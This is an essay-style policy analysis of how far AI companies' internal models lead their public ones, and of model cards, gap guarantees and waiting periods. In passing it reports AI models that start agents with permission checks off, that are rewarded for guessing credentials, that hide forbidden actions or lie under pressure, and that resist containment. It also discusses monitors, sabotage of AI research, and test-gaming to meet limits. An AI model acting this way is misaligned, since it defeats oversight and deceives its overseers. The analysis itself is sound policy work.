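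If a company cannot launch a model without a card, the card will probably appear on time, but staff may rush it. If the company can launch first, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, staff have time to do the card properly but less reason to finish it. Regular reports on fixed dates would avoid some of this, because a slow report would not delay a product.

### Could requirements at release encourage secrecy?

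If releasing a model brings months of extra work and public criticism, a company has a somewhat stronger reason to keep it internal and avoid both. In the worst case, requirements meant to make AI development more open would lead a company to do the fastest part of that work out of public view, using each unreleased model to build the next.

Requiring a model card at release probably isn't enough on its own to make companies withhold models. Writing a card costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a company that wants revenue from customers has to release something. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview even though it didn't put the model on general sale, so the prospect of writing one wasn't the reason for withholding it. The worry is more serious for requirements that could delay a launch by months, and for companies that already earn more from using a model than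 from selling it. Withholding of this kind would also be hard to detect, because a company that kept a model secret to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to say so.

If all the forms, tests and meetings happen before release, employees may come to treat release as the dangerous moment and everything before it as preparation. Even employees who recognize that internal use carries risks might have many launch reviews scheduled but nothing for the day an agent first gets access to the company's research code.

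### What cards are still good for

Model cards published at release are still useful for risks that come from the public, because release is when the public gains access to a model. A company needs to know beforehand whether the model could help people commit crimes or build weapons. METR criticized relying on pre-release tests, but even it did not want companies to stop doing them.

Model cards also help customers. A business choosing a coding agent might want to know that on one outside benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and 24% to 53% for most of the rest. It might also want to know that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to state something false if the lie seems fairly harmless. Anthropic published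 both findings, although the second is unfavorable to its model.

A series of cards creates a record of the company's conclusions that outsiders can use against it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its November model did not reach the higher of its two biological thresholds. But he rejected the card's conclusion that the model did not reach the threshold for dangerously fast automated research, citing METR's days-old estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

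Repeated measurements help too. In one exercise, graders estimated how long people would have needed to reproduce a team's biology work without the model. They estimated 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz reasonably complains that Anthropic has not made clear how high such an estimate would have to be to change the company's mind. Other outsiders compare the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a study that compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic, and others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how open and checkable they are.

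Some of the most useful disclosures in model cards are about internal use. Most of what the public knows about the Mythos Preview incidents comes from its card. In the September card, Anthropic reported that staff's use of Mythos 5.1 had turned up very rare cases of the model starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. It also reported that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Anthropic checked all environments of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training. By the time the card was published, it was too late for outsiders to influence how the company had used the model, but other developers could look for the same fault in their own training, and readers of the next card could look for signs that it had come back.

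Model cards are also convenient, because leading companies already produce them and adding a page to an existing document is easier than creating a new reporting process. A government could reasonably require better cards while it decides what else to require.

A model card can reveal more about current risks inside a company when the released model closely resembles the best one its staff are using. If the two are nearly the same, the newest card describes both fairly well, apart from differences in safeguards and access. But if the internal model is the equivalent of a year ahead, even a fully accurate card may describe a model that the company's researchers stopped using long ago.

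## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

Nobody outside the AI companies has measured how far their best internal models are ahead of the best public ones. Outsiders have to estimate the gap from release dates, a few remarkable results and what employees tell journalists. Their answer also depends on whether they measure it in time or in capability.

### Months and points

The gap in time is how long a company's staff have a model before the public gets one as good. The gap in capability is how much better the internal model is at a given moment. The rate of progress links the two:

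capability gap = delay × rate of progress

Epoch AI found that the record score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay in release would put unreleased models about 3.5 points ahead of public ones. If progress were four times faster, the same delay would put them about 14 points ahead.

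| Delay | At 14 points a year | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |

For scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 a year later. So at four times the usual pace, a three-month delay would put the models staff use about as far ahead of public ones as Fable 5 is ahead of o3-pro. The middle column may be closest to the present, at least for Anthropic, since METR estimated in October 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

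Small gaps between models are hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a 3.5-point gap is about as large as the margin of error on one model's score.

The formula also assumes a steady rate of progress. If progress is accelerating, the same delay means a bigger difference each year. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay about giving outside safety researchers the newest models, illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In this forecast, the best internal model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the corresponding speedups are 84 and 9 times. These figures are guesses, and according to the essay they probably overstate the difference for outsiders, because AI helps less with their work than with programming.

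### The Mythos dates

Claude Mythos is the best-documented recent case.

- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a few partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, and trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards.
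- **12 June:** The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 came back, a day after the Commerce Department lifted the order, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

The public therefore waited six weeks to hear of Mythos Preview and 15 weeks to use a comparable model. It lost access to that model three days later and regained it in the eighteenth week.

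In one area, hacking, the public still had nothing close to what Anthropic's staff had been using since the winter. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and performs about as well as that model on them. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's data include no score for Mythos Preview, but they allow a rough estimate of the general gap. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so Mythos Preview was probably no better overall than Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The best public model on 24 February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. Mythos Preview was therefore probably at most about 6 points ahead, or a little over five months of progress at the usual rate. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, less than a point below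 Fable 5. Each score could be off by about 3 points, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score somewhat. Still, OpenAI seems to have closed most of the general gap while Anthropic was holding its model back.

We can't tell from the dates what else Anthropic had. By 9 June its staff may already have been using a better model than Mythos 5, in which case the release narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

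Some earlier delays were longer. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck on Redwood Research's blog, reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Buck thought companies had since become much quicker to release models, and guessed that working inside one was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck informally asked staff at AI companies, who gave similar answers. The guess covers everything an employee learns, including how the company trains its models to behave, so it isn't quite an estimate of how far ahead the unreleased models are.

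*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months, but gives no calculation. Together, the two guesses would put the gap at about 3 to 7 points at the old rate of progress and 6 to 14 at twice that rate.

### Signs of a larger gap

In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped prove results on hundreds of other problems. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios investigation, cites both as public evidence of how powerful the unreleased models are.

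These results are good evidence that each company had a model with remarkable mathematical ability that nobody outside could use, but they don't show how far behind the public models were. Measuring that would require giving the best public model the same problems, computing power and expert help. A research version might also be unusually good at mathematics but no better than the public model at running an office. Even a large lead in mathematics could last only two months if the company then released a similar model.

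Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

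With that many sources at two companies, we can be fairly confident that the debate is real and that many insiders think the gap is large. But Mills's report contains no test scores to measure the gap, and "far more powerful" could describe six months of ordinary progress or two years of it. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that its internal models were much stronger. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

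The companies could answer much of this question by publishing their own measurements. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December, acknowledged that AI companies rarely share such data. A curve that included every internal model, with its release date if it had one, would show how far the company's pretraining was ahead of its public models. It would not measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

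### What could widen the gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the leading company will have less and less reason to release its best model. A release takes a lot of work that does nothing for research and slows the company down as it races to build the next model. The company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for jobs such as making slides, which its own researchers may not need.

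Patel also expects releases to become unpopular, and thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, a company might avoid a political fight by keeping the model to itself. The company may also see sales of today's models as trivial next to what it hopes to earn by reaching superintelligence first. Patel would therefore bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been public for 90 days.

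The point about costs is convincing, and the extra safeguards Anthropic built for Fable 5 are already an example. The point about revenue is more speculative. Investors would have to keep paying for enormous amounts of computing power while the company passes up sales, in the hope of a prize that someone else might win.

Anthropic has already withheld Mythos Preview from general release for fear of misuse, although it said its safety policy did not require this. Other companies may do the same as their models become more dangerous. They can also release a restricted version, as Anthropic did in June. This gives the public a new model, but it still lags behind the unrestricted one in the fields the filters cover.

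*Model access for third-parties* did not expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap. Several commenters disagreed, including outside safety researchers who said Fable 5's filters were blocking parts of their work. The essay adds that outsiders may be unable to afford as much use of a model as the company's staff get.

Holding back a release widens the gap less if the company also slows its training. In November, Amodei (2026) disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) covered the essay for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Such a delay should slow the growth of the gap, though Anthropic can still improve the models it already has.

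Governments can also delay releases. While the order against Fable 5 was in force, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Both delays were short. Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, and Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce", and *Model access for third-parties* predicts that officials will become more involved in release decisions and will act slowly.

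A government restriction doesn't necessarily widen the gap. The order against Fable 5 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lifland noted in *Beware delaying public deployment* that it may have delayed internal use as well, though not development. A rule that applied only to customers would not have affected the company's research.

### What could narrow it

AI companies have so far earned most of their money by selling access to better models. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how a company could keep its revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The essay's author replied that it could sell models of roughly Mythos's level to many more customers, demonstrate newer ones privately to investors, or get government funding, but gave only about a 10% chance that this would be the last generation on general sale. Anthropic has since released Fable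 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so the commenter's scepticism looks justified for now.

Competition discourages companies from holding models back. In Epoch AI's data, public models set new records on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April and 9 June 2026. OpenAI set two of these records while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, and a customer who wanted the best available model in May had little reason to wait for Anthropic. Buck doubted that OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months, as it had with GPT-4.

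Companies also learn from releases. Buck recalls that the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it. Millions of users try things that no internal team would think of, and they find uses and faults. Lifland considers this one of the main benefits of public release, and thinks that a company misses most of it by giving a model to only a few partners. A company that mainly wants its models to get better at AI research has less of this incentive to release them, since its own staff are the users whose feedback matters most.

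Of these three pressures, competition has probably done the most to keep the gap small, but it works only while the leading companies are close together. Buck expects that a company whose AI sped up its research enough to give it a secure lead could release less, because its rivals would be too far behind to pressure it. With research moving faster, each month it waited would also leave the public further behind than a month does now.

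## Could a guaranteed limit on the gap make release-time reports meaningful?

Competition currently helps keep internal models from getting very far ahead of public ones, but that may not last. An AI company could instead offer a gap guarantee, a binding promise, checkable by outsiders, that its best internal model will never be more than a stated amount ahead of its best public one. Outsiders could then learn something about the models they can't see from the newest model card.

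Without such a promise, a card sets only a minimum. If the public model has capability P, the company clearly has at least one model that good, but it may have a much better one. Let I be the capability of the best model the company's staff are using, and g the largest gap the guarantee allows. Then:

I ≤ P + g

Suppose the company has also shown that its safeguards are good enough for any model up to some level S. Those safeguards are good enough for the unreleased models too if:

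P + g ≤ S

The difference between S and P is the safety buffer, meaning how much better than the public model a new model could be before the safeguards stopped being adequate. So the guarantee works if the largest gap it allows is no bigger than the buffer. Without a guarantee, outsiders can't know whether any buffer is big enough.

The limit applies every day, so a card can stay informative for months. If the company releases nothing between spring and autumn, its internal models must stay within g of the spring model throughout. The limit also covers models that the company never intends to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

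### A worked example

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic had guaranteed a gap of at most 5 points, outsiders would have known that nobody at the company was using a model above 167.5.

A gap of five points is realistic. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's report on Anthropic to compare the company's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, and found that the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average. That figure uses Anthropic's version of the index, so it may not match Epoch AI's scale exactly.

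A sensible target for the buffer is for safeguards to handle any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. In January 2025, METR similarly urged companies to forecast what their future models could do and avoid developing any that their safeguards couldn't handle. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. Safeguards adequate up to 169.5 would therefore cover every model the guarantee allows, with 2 points to spare.

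If progress becomes twice as fast, the limit is still 167.5, but the company reaches it sooner. Gaining 5 points takes a little over four months at the old rate, about two months at twice that rate and about one month at four times. Each time the company reaches the limit, it must either release a better model or stop giving its staff better ones. It also has to strengthen its safeguards more often, because a 7-point buffer that lasts six months at the old rate lasts only three at twice that rate.

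The 2 spare points may not be enough to allow for measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about 3 points in each direction. If the internal model's score is equally uncertain, and the two errors are independent, the measured gap could be wrong by about 4.6 points. A measured gap of 5 points, the company's limit, could therefore be a true gap of almost 10. Running both models on the same tests under the same conditions would help, because some of the errors would cancel. Otherwise the company needs a lower limit or a bigger buffer.

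Capability also increases in jumps. Mythos Preview was probably at most about 6 points ahead of the best public model when Anthropic's staff first received it, so it could have broken a 5-point limit on its first day. The company could have kept it from staff until public models caught up, but someone could still have stolen the weights. To cover theft, a guarantee would have to apply to every model the company has trained, whether or not anyone uses it. This would be hard to guarantee because a company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it.

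### Earlier proposals to limit the gap

Proposals of this kind go back at least to April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and expected companies to keep their most important models secret for longer. He wanted companies that reached certain test scores to publish their best internal results and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. That access would have closed the gap for those researchers but not for the public.

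Stricter proposals followed in 2026. In a footnote to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland argued that companies should publicly release any model that could nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for their own research. In November, Brinton proposed that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Eight days later, Patel proposed the 90-day rule.

These proposals were mostly meant to slow AI research, prevent a few people from gaining too much power, or let more people study the models. Making model cards more informative is a more modest aim, but achieving it still depends on what the company measures, which versions it counts and who checks.

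### What counts as capability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many kinds of tests, so a company could meet a 5-point limit on it and still have an internal model that was far better than any public model at AI research but ordinary at most other things. That gap would matter most, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors.

Even a test of research ability can give different results depending on what it measures. In TasteVal, for example, the best models' efficiency with chip time had recently improved much faster than the quality of their final results. A company short of chips might therefore appear to be well within a limit on final quality just as its models were becoming much more useful to it. It would be safer to set separate limits for AI research, hacking and biology, and to require the company to meet all of them.

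A gap limit also gives companies an unusual reason to manipulate test scores. Companies normally want all their models to look good, but under a limit, a company benefits if its internal model looks weak compared with its public one. It could train the public model on problems resembling those in the test, then give the internal model too little time or too few attempts. Testers would therefore need to choose the conditions themselves and try hard to get the best performance from the internal model.

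Filters make the comparison harder. Fable 5.1 passes some requests about AI research to an older model, so a customer who tests it on those tasks may be testing the older model instead. The gap in research ability may be very large if the guarantee measures only what customers can use. Measuring what the public model could do without its filters would require someone to test it with the filters off.

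Outside testers don't always have that access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a METR staff member wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be pretty bad for METR's ability to measure AI research skills. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without the filter on AI research. OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. These comments date from mid-2026, so access may have changed, but the problem will return whenever a company adds a new filter.

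### Similar models can behave differently

A limit on capability doesn't limit how badly a model behaves. Two models with almost the same capability score can behave quite differently, perhaps because one trained in a faulty environment. For example, Anthropic found that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login details, which a general capability score would not reveal.

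A small improvement in capability might also cause a large change in behaviour. Kokotajlo distinguishes between faults that lead an AI to stop people from noticing and correcting them, and faults that don't. A model that is bad at deception may gain nothing by trying it, while a slightly better model might succeed. So even if a card finds that the public model rarely lies, we can't assume that a model 5 points better will be about as honest.

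The inference is more reliable for safeguards that would work even against a hostile model. A company might cut an agent off from the internet, prevent it from changing important code without approval, and have another system monitor everything it does. Whether the agent could get around these measures depends mostly on its capability, which the guarantee limits.

But the company still has to show that the safeguards work up to P + g, and a test with the public model shows only that they work at P. Testers could make the test harder than real use by telling the public model how the monitoring works, giving it extra time, or having skilled people help it plan an attack. If the safeguards still hold, they probably work somewhat above P. The company can also test them against the internal model, though the Hugging Face intrusion showed that such a test could be dangerous.

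### Special versions and larger budgets

Release dates can also give a misleading idea of what staff have. *Model access for third-parties* lists five reasons why insiders might be able to do more with AI than outsiders can:

- The company never releases its best model.
- It releases the model late.
- It adds safeguards that limit what outsiders can do.
- It charges too much for heavy use, or restricts how much anyone can use.
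- It keeps some techniques to itself, such as fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular kind of task.

According to the essay, the first two will probably matter most and the last least. A rule requiring prompt release would address only the first two. A company could release a model on time and still fine-tune a private copy on years of its own research records, which no customer has.

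Computing power is easy to overlook, but a model that can attempt a problem a thousand times, or work on it for a week, may solve something it couldn't solve in one short session. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the passage, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate, over 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. These totals don't show how much computing power a typical task gets, but few if any customers could afford to use Claude on that scale.

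So the most useful comparison is between the internal model as researchers use it, with their usual tools and computing budget, and the public model as an outsider can use it. Measured that way, the gap would probably be larger than Brinton's 5 points. A company could still make an honest guarantee, but it would need a higher limit and stronger safeguards.

### Who would check?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often make real improvements when the public notices a problem with a released system. This can't happen with an internal model that the public can't examine. The public also couldn't check a company's claim that the gap is small, so an outside verifier would need to see the models.

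*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a related rule requiring any company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. The essay argues that this would be relatively easy to check, because a verifier would only need to compare the model that staff use with the one that rivals get. That is too optimistic, because the verifier would also have to find any models the company hasn't declared, which is harder. The essay concedes that checking any rule about internal models would take much more technical capacity than the US government has.

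A verifier could look for undeclared models by comparing the company's list of models with records of its training runs and computing use, and by interviewing staff in private. It could also test the best declared model. METR has done part of this work at Anthropic, where it obtained scores for several internal models. This suggests that checking is feasible when a company cooperates, but not that it would work if a company tried to hide something.

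A limit on the gap should apply from the first time any team uses a model for real work. Brinton notes that METR's chart dated each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. That is reasonable for a chart, but a binding rule that did the same would let thirty researchers use a model for months before the limit applied. This matters more if, as Kokotajlo expects, companies restrict their most advanced models to a few secretive teams.

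A company might also call a model an experiment while using it for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that an unclear boundary between research and deployment can let companies avoid rules for systems they already rely on. A list of activities that count as use, such as writing training code or generating training data, would leave less room to dispute whether a model is in use.

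Once a verifier has measured the best internal model, the company could publish that score, but a guaranteed limit on the gap would reveal less to competitors. The verifier could confirm that the gap was below 5 points without disclosing anything else about the unreleased model, and outsiders could use the score on the public card to work out the most the internal model could have scored. A guarantee also limits what the company may do later, whereas a published score describes only a model it already has.

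### Three ways to write the limit

A company could promise to limit the gap in capability, set a deadline for releasing or disclosing each model, or follow Patel's rule. Outsiders would learn something different from each promise.

| Promise | What outsiders could infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models stay within g points of the public one | The most capable model staff could be using now | Depends on a good measure of capability |
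| The company releases each model within a fixed number of days | The most capable model staff could have been using that many days ago | Allows a bigger gap as progress speeds up |
| The company publishes a card for each model within a fixed number of days | What staff's models could do that many days ago | Outsiders may be unable to test the model |
| A model must be public for 90 days before it helps build its successor | Outsiders have had at least 90 days with any model used for that work | Allows other internal uses before release |

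A deadline is much easier to check than a capability limit, because a date is less open to dispute than a test score. But it puts an upper limit on the capability of today's internal models only if we know how fast the company has progressed since its last model card. At the old rate of progress, the gap that a 90-day deadline allows fits easily within the 7-point buffer. At twice that rate, the gap uses up the whole buffer, and at four times that rate, it is twice what the safeguards can handle. The company could meet the deadline while the card became much less useful, so the deadline would need to get shorter as research accelerated.

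A company can meet a limit on the capability gap either by releasing models sooner, which gives the public more powerful AI, or by slowing its internal progress, which leaves its own staff with less powerful AI. A company in a close race would probably prefer to release sooner, and would slow down only if it couldn't make the model safe enough for the public in time.

A company might also look for an easier way to comply. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* mentions two problems with its own proposal that also apply here: a company could offer outsiders a deliberately weakened model, or charge an absurd price for the real one. A release should count only if people can use a version close to the internal one at a price related to its running cost.

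Government orders could complicate any of these promises. When a US government order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the gap widened overnight because the company's public capability fell, although its internal models hadn't improved. Including this period raises Brinton's estimate of the average gap to 5.4 points. A guarantee would have to specify whether the company must withdraw its internal models too or gets extra time to close the gap. Extra time would be fairer to the company, but outsiders would temporarily lose the assurance the limit was supposed to provide.

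### Patel's 90-day rule

Patel offered the rule as an amendment to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a new model may help develop a more capable one. In Patel's version, the waiting period would start only when the company releases the model to the public, and the rule would apply to the whole industry. Companies could still take time to make a model honest and build safeguards before releasing it.

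Patel's example is that Anthropic should not have used Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable was also available to the public. If we treat Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, as the public version of Mythos Preview, the rule would have prevented Anthropic from using Mythos Preview to build a successor until 7 September, more than six months after staff got it. The date would have been later if the time Fable 5 spent offline did not count. But a company facing such a rule would probably have tried to release the model sooner.

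For AI research, this rule is stricter than a small limit on the gap. Companies could use a model to help build its successors only after outsiders had been using it for at least three months, so there would be no secret lead to estimate. Companies would continue their research with those older models, which is also why Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that even a simple waiting period would slow progress less than one might hope.

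The rule is weaker for other risks. It would not stop a company from training a very capable model and keeping the weights where someone could steal them. It also might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, not building a successor. To cover these risks, a company would still need a limit on all its internal models.

It may also be hard to tell when a model is helping to build its successor. Writing training code clearly counts, but fixing a general programming tool that the training team uses is less clear. A broad rule might forbid most internal use of new models, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid. If companies had to keep logs of their agents' work, a verifier could at least check the doubtful cases.

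### Should companies release powerful models sooner?

Guaranteeing a limit on the gap would encourage a company to release models earlier, unless it slowed down internally. Lifland and Patel both want a smaller gap, partly because they don't want a few people at one company to be the only ones with the most powerful AI. Lifland adds that outsiders could use better public models for safety research and for tools that help people reason and coordinate. Outsiders would also have more time to understand what AI can do. Patel expects repeated public releases to help companies correct misbehaviour and to make it harder for governments to ignore rapid progress.

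One objection to such a limit is that the newest models may be too dangerous to release. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills believed this about models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Patel replies that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

This is persuasive when the danger comes from the model itself. If a company's monitors can't reliably catch a model doing something harmful for a customer, they may also miss a group of agents tampering with training data. A successor trained on that data could be even harder to control, so a mistake during research might be worse than one in public.

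But Patel goes too far in arguing that the problems of safe release are a subset of the problems of safe internal research, because some dangers come from the users. Suppose a model has no harmful goals and reliably follows instructions, but a determined criminal can trick it into helping with a biological weapon. It might be fairly safe when used by a few hundred vetted researchers but very dangerous when available to millions of strangers. Keeping that model internal could be reasonable, even if the company used it for AI research.

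It's also unclear how much 90 days without trouble would prove. AdamYedidia was largely convinced by Patel's essay but doubted that such a period of public use would be strong evidence that a model was safe for AI research. Public use would help to reveal rare faults, such as the forbidden actions that Mythos Preview occasionally tried to hide, but customers wouldn't ask the model to change Anthropic's training code. Patel would even allow public models to refuse advanced AI research, in which case public use wouldn't test them on the work that matters most.

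Lifland acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but would prefer the company to try the model first where less is at stake. Ordinary office work and public use could both serve this purpose. A model that behaved well there would still need separate tests on AI research.

#### Misuse and the defenders' head start

In mid-2026, Lifland thought the risk of a catastrophe from public use of Mythos-level models was quite low, and tentatively believed Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. For the first models that do pose a serious risk, Lifland expects delaying public release to reduce misuse in the short term. The effect over the following one to five years is less clear, because public release also lets people learn about the dangers by using the models, and lets more of them prepare defences.

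The best policy may differ between fields. Lifland suspects that attackers have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, defenders often need to find the same flaws as attackers, so a blanket refusal would hinder both.

That makes a head start for defenders especially useful in cybersecurity. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public received Fable 5, and they kept an advantage in hacking afterward. A 5-point limit would allow a head start of about nine weeks at twice the old rate of progress, if the model started level with the public one. At four times the old rate, it would allow only about a month, which may be too short to repair widely used software.

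Separate limits for different capabilities would help. A company could be allowed a larger gap in hacking, with stronger safeguards to match, and a small one in AI research. It could also give defenders the unrestricted model first and release a filtered version to everyone else. Outsiders would then know that the company might be far ahead in hacking, which is less reassuring than a small gap but much better than not knowing.

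Lifland considers a more extreme strategy, in which companies always keep public models well behind internal ones to give defenders the biggest possible advantage. This might work best against misuse in the near to medium term. But it would be expensive, and companies would need the discipline to maintain it for years. If a company then suddenly released a much better model, society might be less prepared than if public models had improved gradually.

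#### Help to rivals

Earlier release would also help rival companies with their own research. Lifland considers this a substantial drawback but guesses that the benefits of release outweigh it. Lifland also notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research.

Such a block would also hide the public model's research ability from most outsiders, and that is the most important ability to measure for a gap guarantee. The best compromise is probably to filter the public version and give trusted evaluators unfiltered access. Evaluators could then measure both the public and internal models properly, without competitors getting a model that helps with their research.

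*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* takes the opposite view and treats helping rivals as the purpose of the policy. Suppose Anthropic develops a model excellent at AI research but has to share it with Google DeepMind. DeepMind can combine it with its own scientific data and perhaps build a better science model than Anthropic can. Anthropic then has less reason to spend heavily on automating research, since its competitors will share the reward. The essay argues that all the companies might slow down without anyone ordering them to.

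This may be true in the long run, but the essay concedes that progress would probably speed up at first as weaker companies caught up. A slowdown would then be harder to negotiate because more companies would have to agree. Good coding models also bring in a lot of revenue, so companies would keep improving them even if the models gave no advantage in research. The essay doesn't estimate whether the eventual slowdown would make up for the initial acceleration.

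Kokotajlo once opposed openness because it might intensify the race, but came to think that rivals would race almost as hard anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about secret American projects through spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. These are better arguments for disclosing what a model can do than for giving everyone access, because using a model every day could help a rival more than knowing that it exists.

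#### Disclosure without release

A company could therefore set a deadline for publishing a card and leave the date of public release open. Anthropic came close to this when it published a detailed card for Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the general public. Outsiders learned about the model's hacking ability and misbehaviour, but most would-be attackers still couldn't use it.

This wouldn't give Lifland and Patel everything they want. The company would keep the advantages of a better model, and the public would have to trust the card until someone outside could test the model. But for a model with serious potential for misuse, a verified card on a fixed deadline seems better than rushing the model out to meet a gap limit. If the company also wants to use that model for AI research, Patel's objection remains strong, and slowing down internally is the safer way to keep the gap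 small.

Lifland adds that people might support delaying public release because they hope delays to internal use will follow. Lifland thinks this could work in some circumstances, but wants people relying on it to admit that, at least to themselves. Until internal use is delayed too, delaying public release widens the gap.

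## What would a waiting period before internal research use achieve?

Under a waiting period, a company may test a newly trained model but may not use it to develop more capable models until a set time has passed. Research continues in the meantime, because staff keep using older models whose waiting periods have ended. Some researchers call the waiting period a deployment lag.

A waiting period gives the company time to find faults before the model works on its successor's code or data. It also slows the loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that waiting would postpone when an AI could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals to the next model. Their best guess in August was that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

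A freeze is a stricter alternative. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines it as a fixed capability level above which no model may do AI research. Under a waiting period, the permitted level keeps rising as newer models finish their wait.

### Who has proposed one?

In November 2026, Amodei made a "speed limit" one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. He wanted to prevent the extreme case in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, but he saw no reason to stop the minor uses companies have made of AI for years, such as writing code to filter training data. As Lifland quotes the proposal, the speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei called the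 wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic also began a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the 14 days, Anthropic commits not to use the model for research to make future models more capable. On that wording, staff can still use it for office work from the first day.

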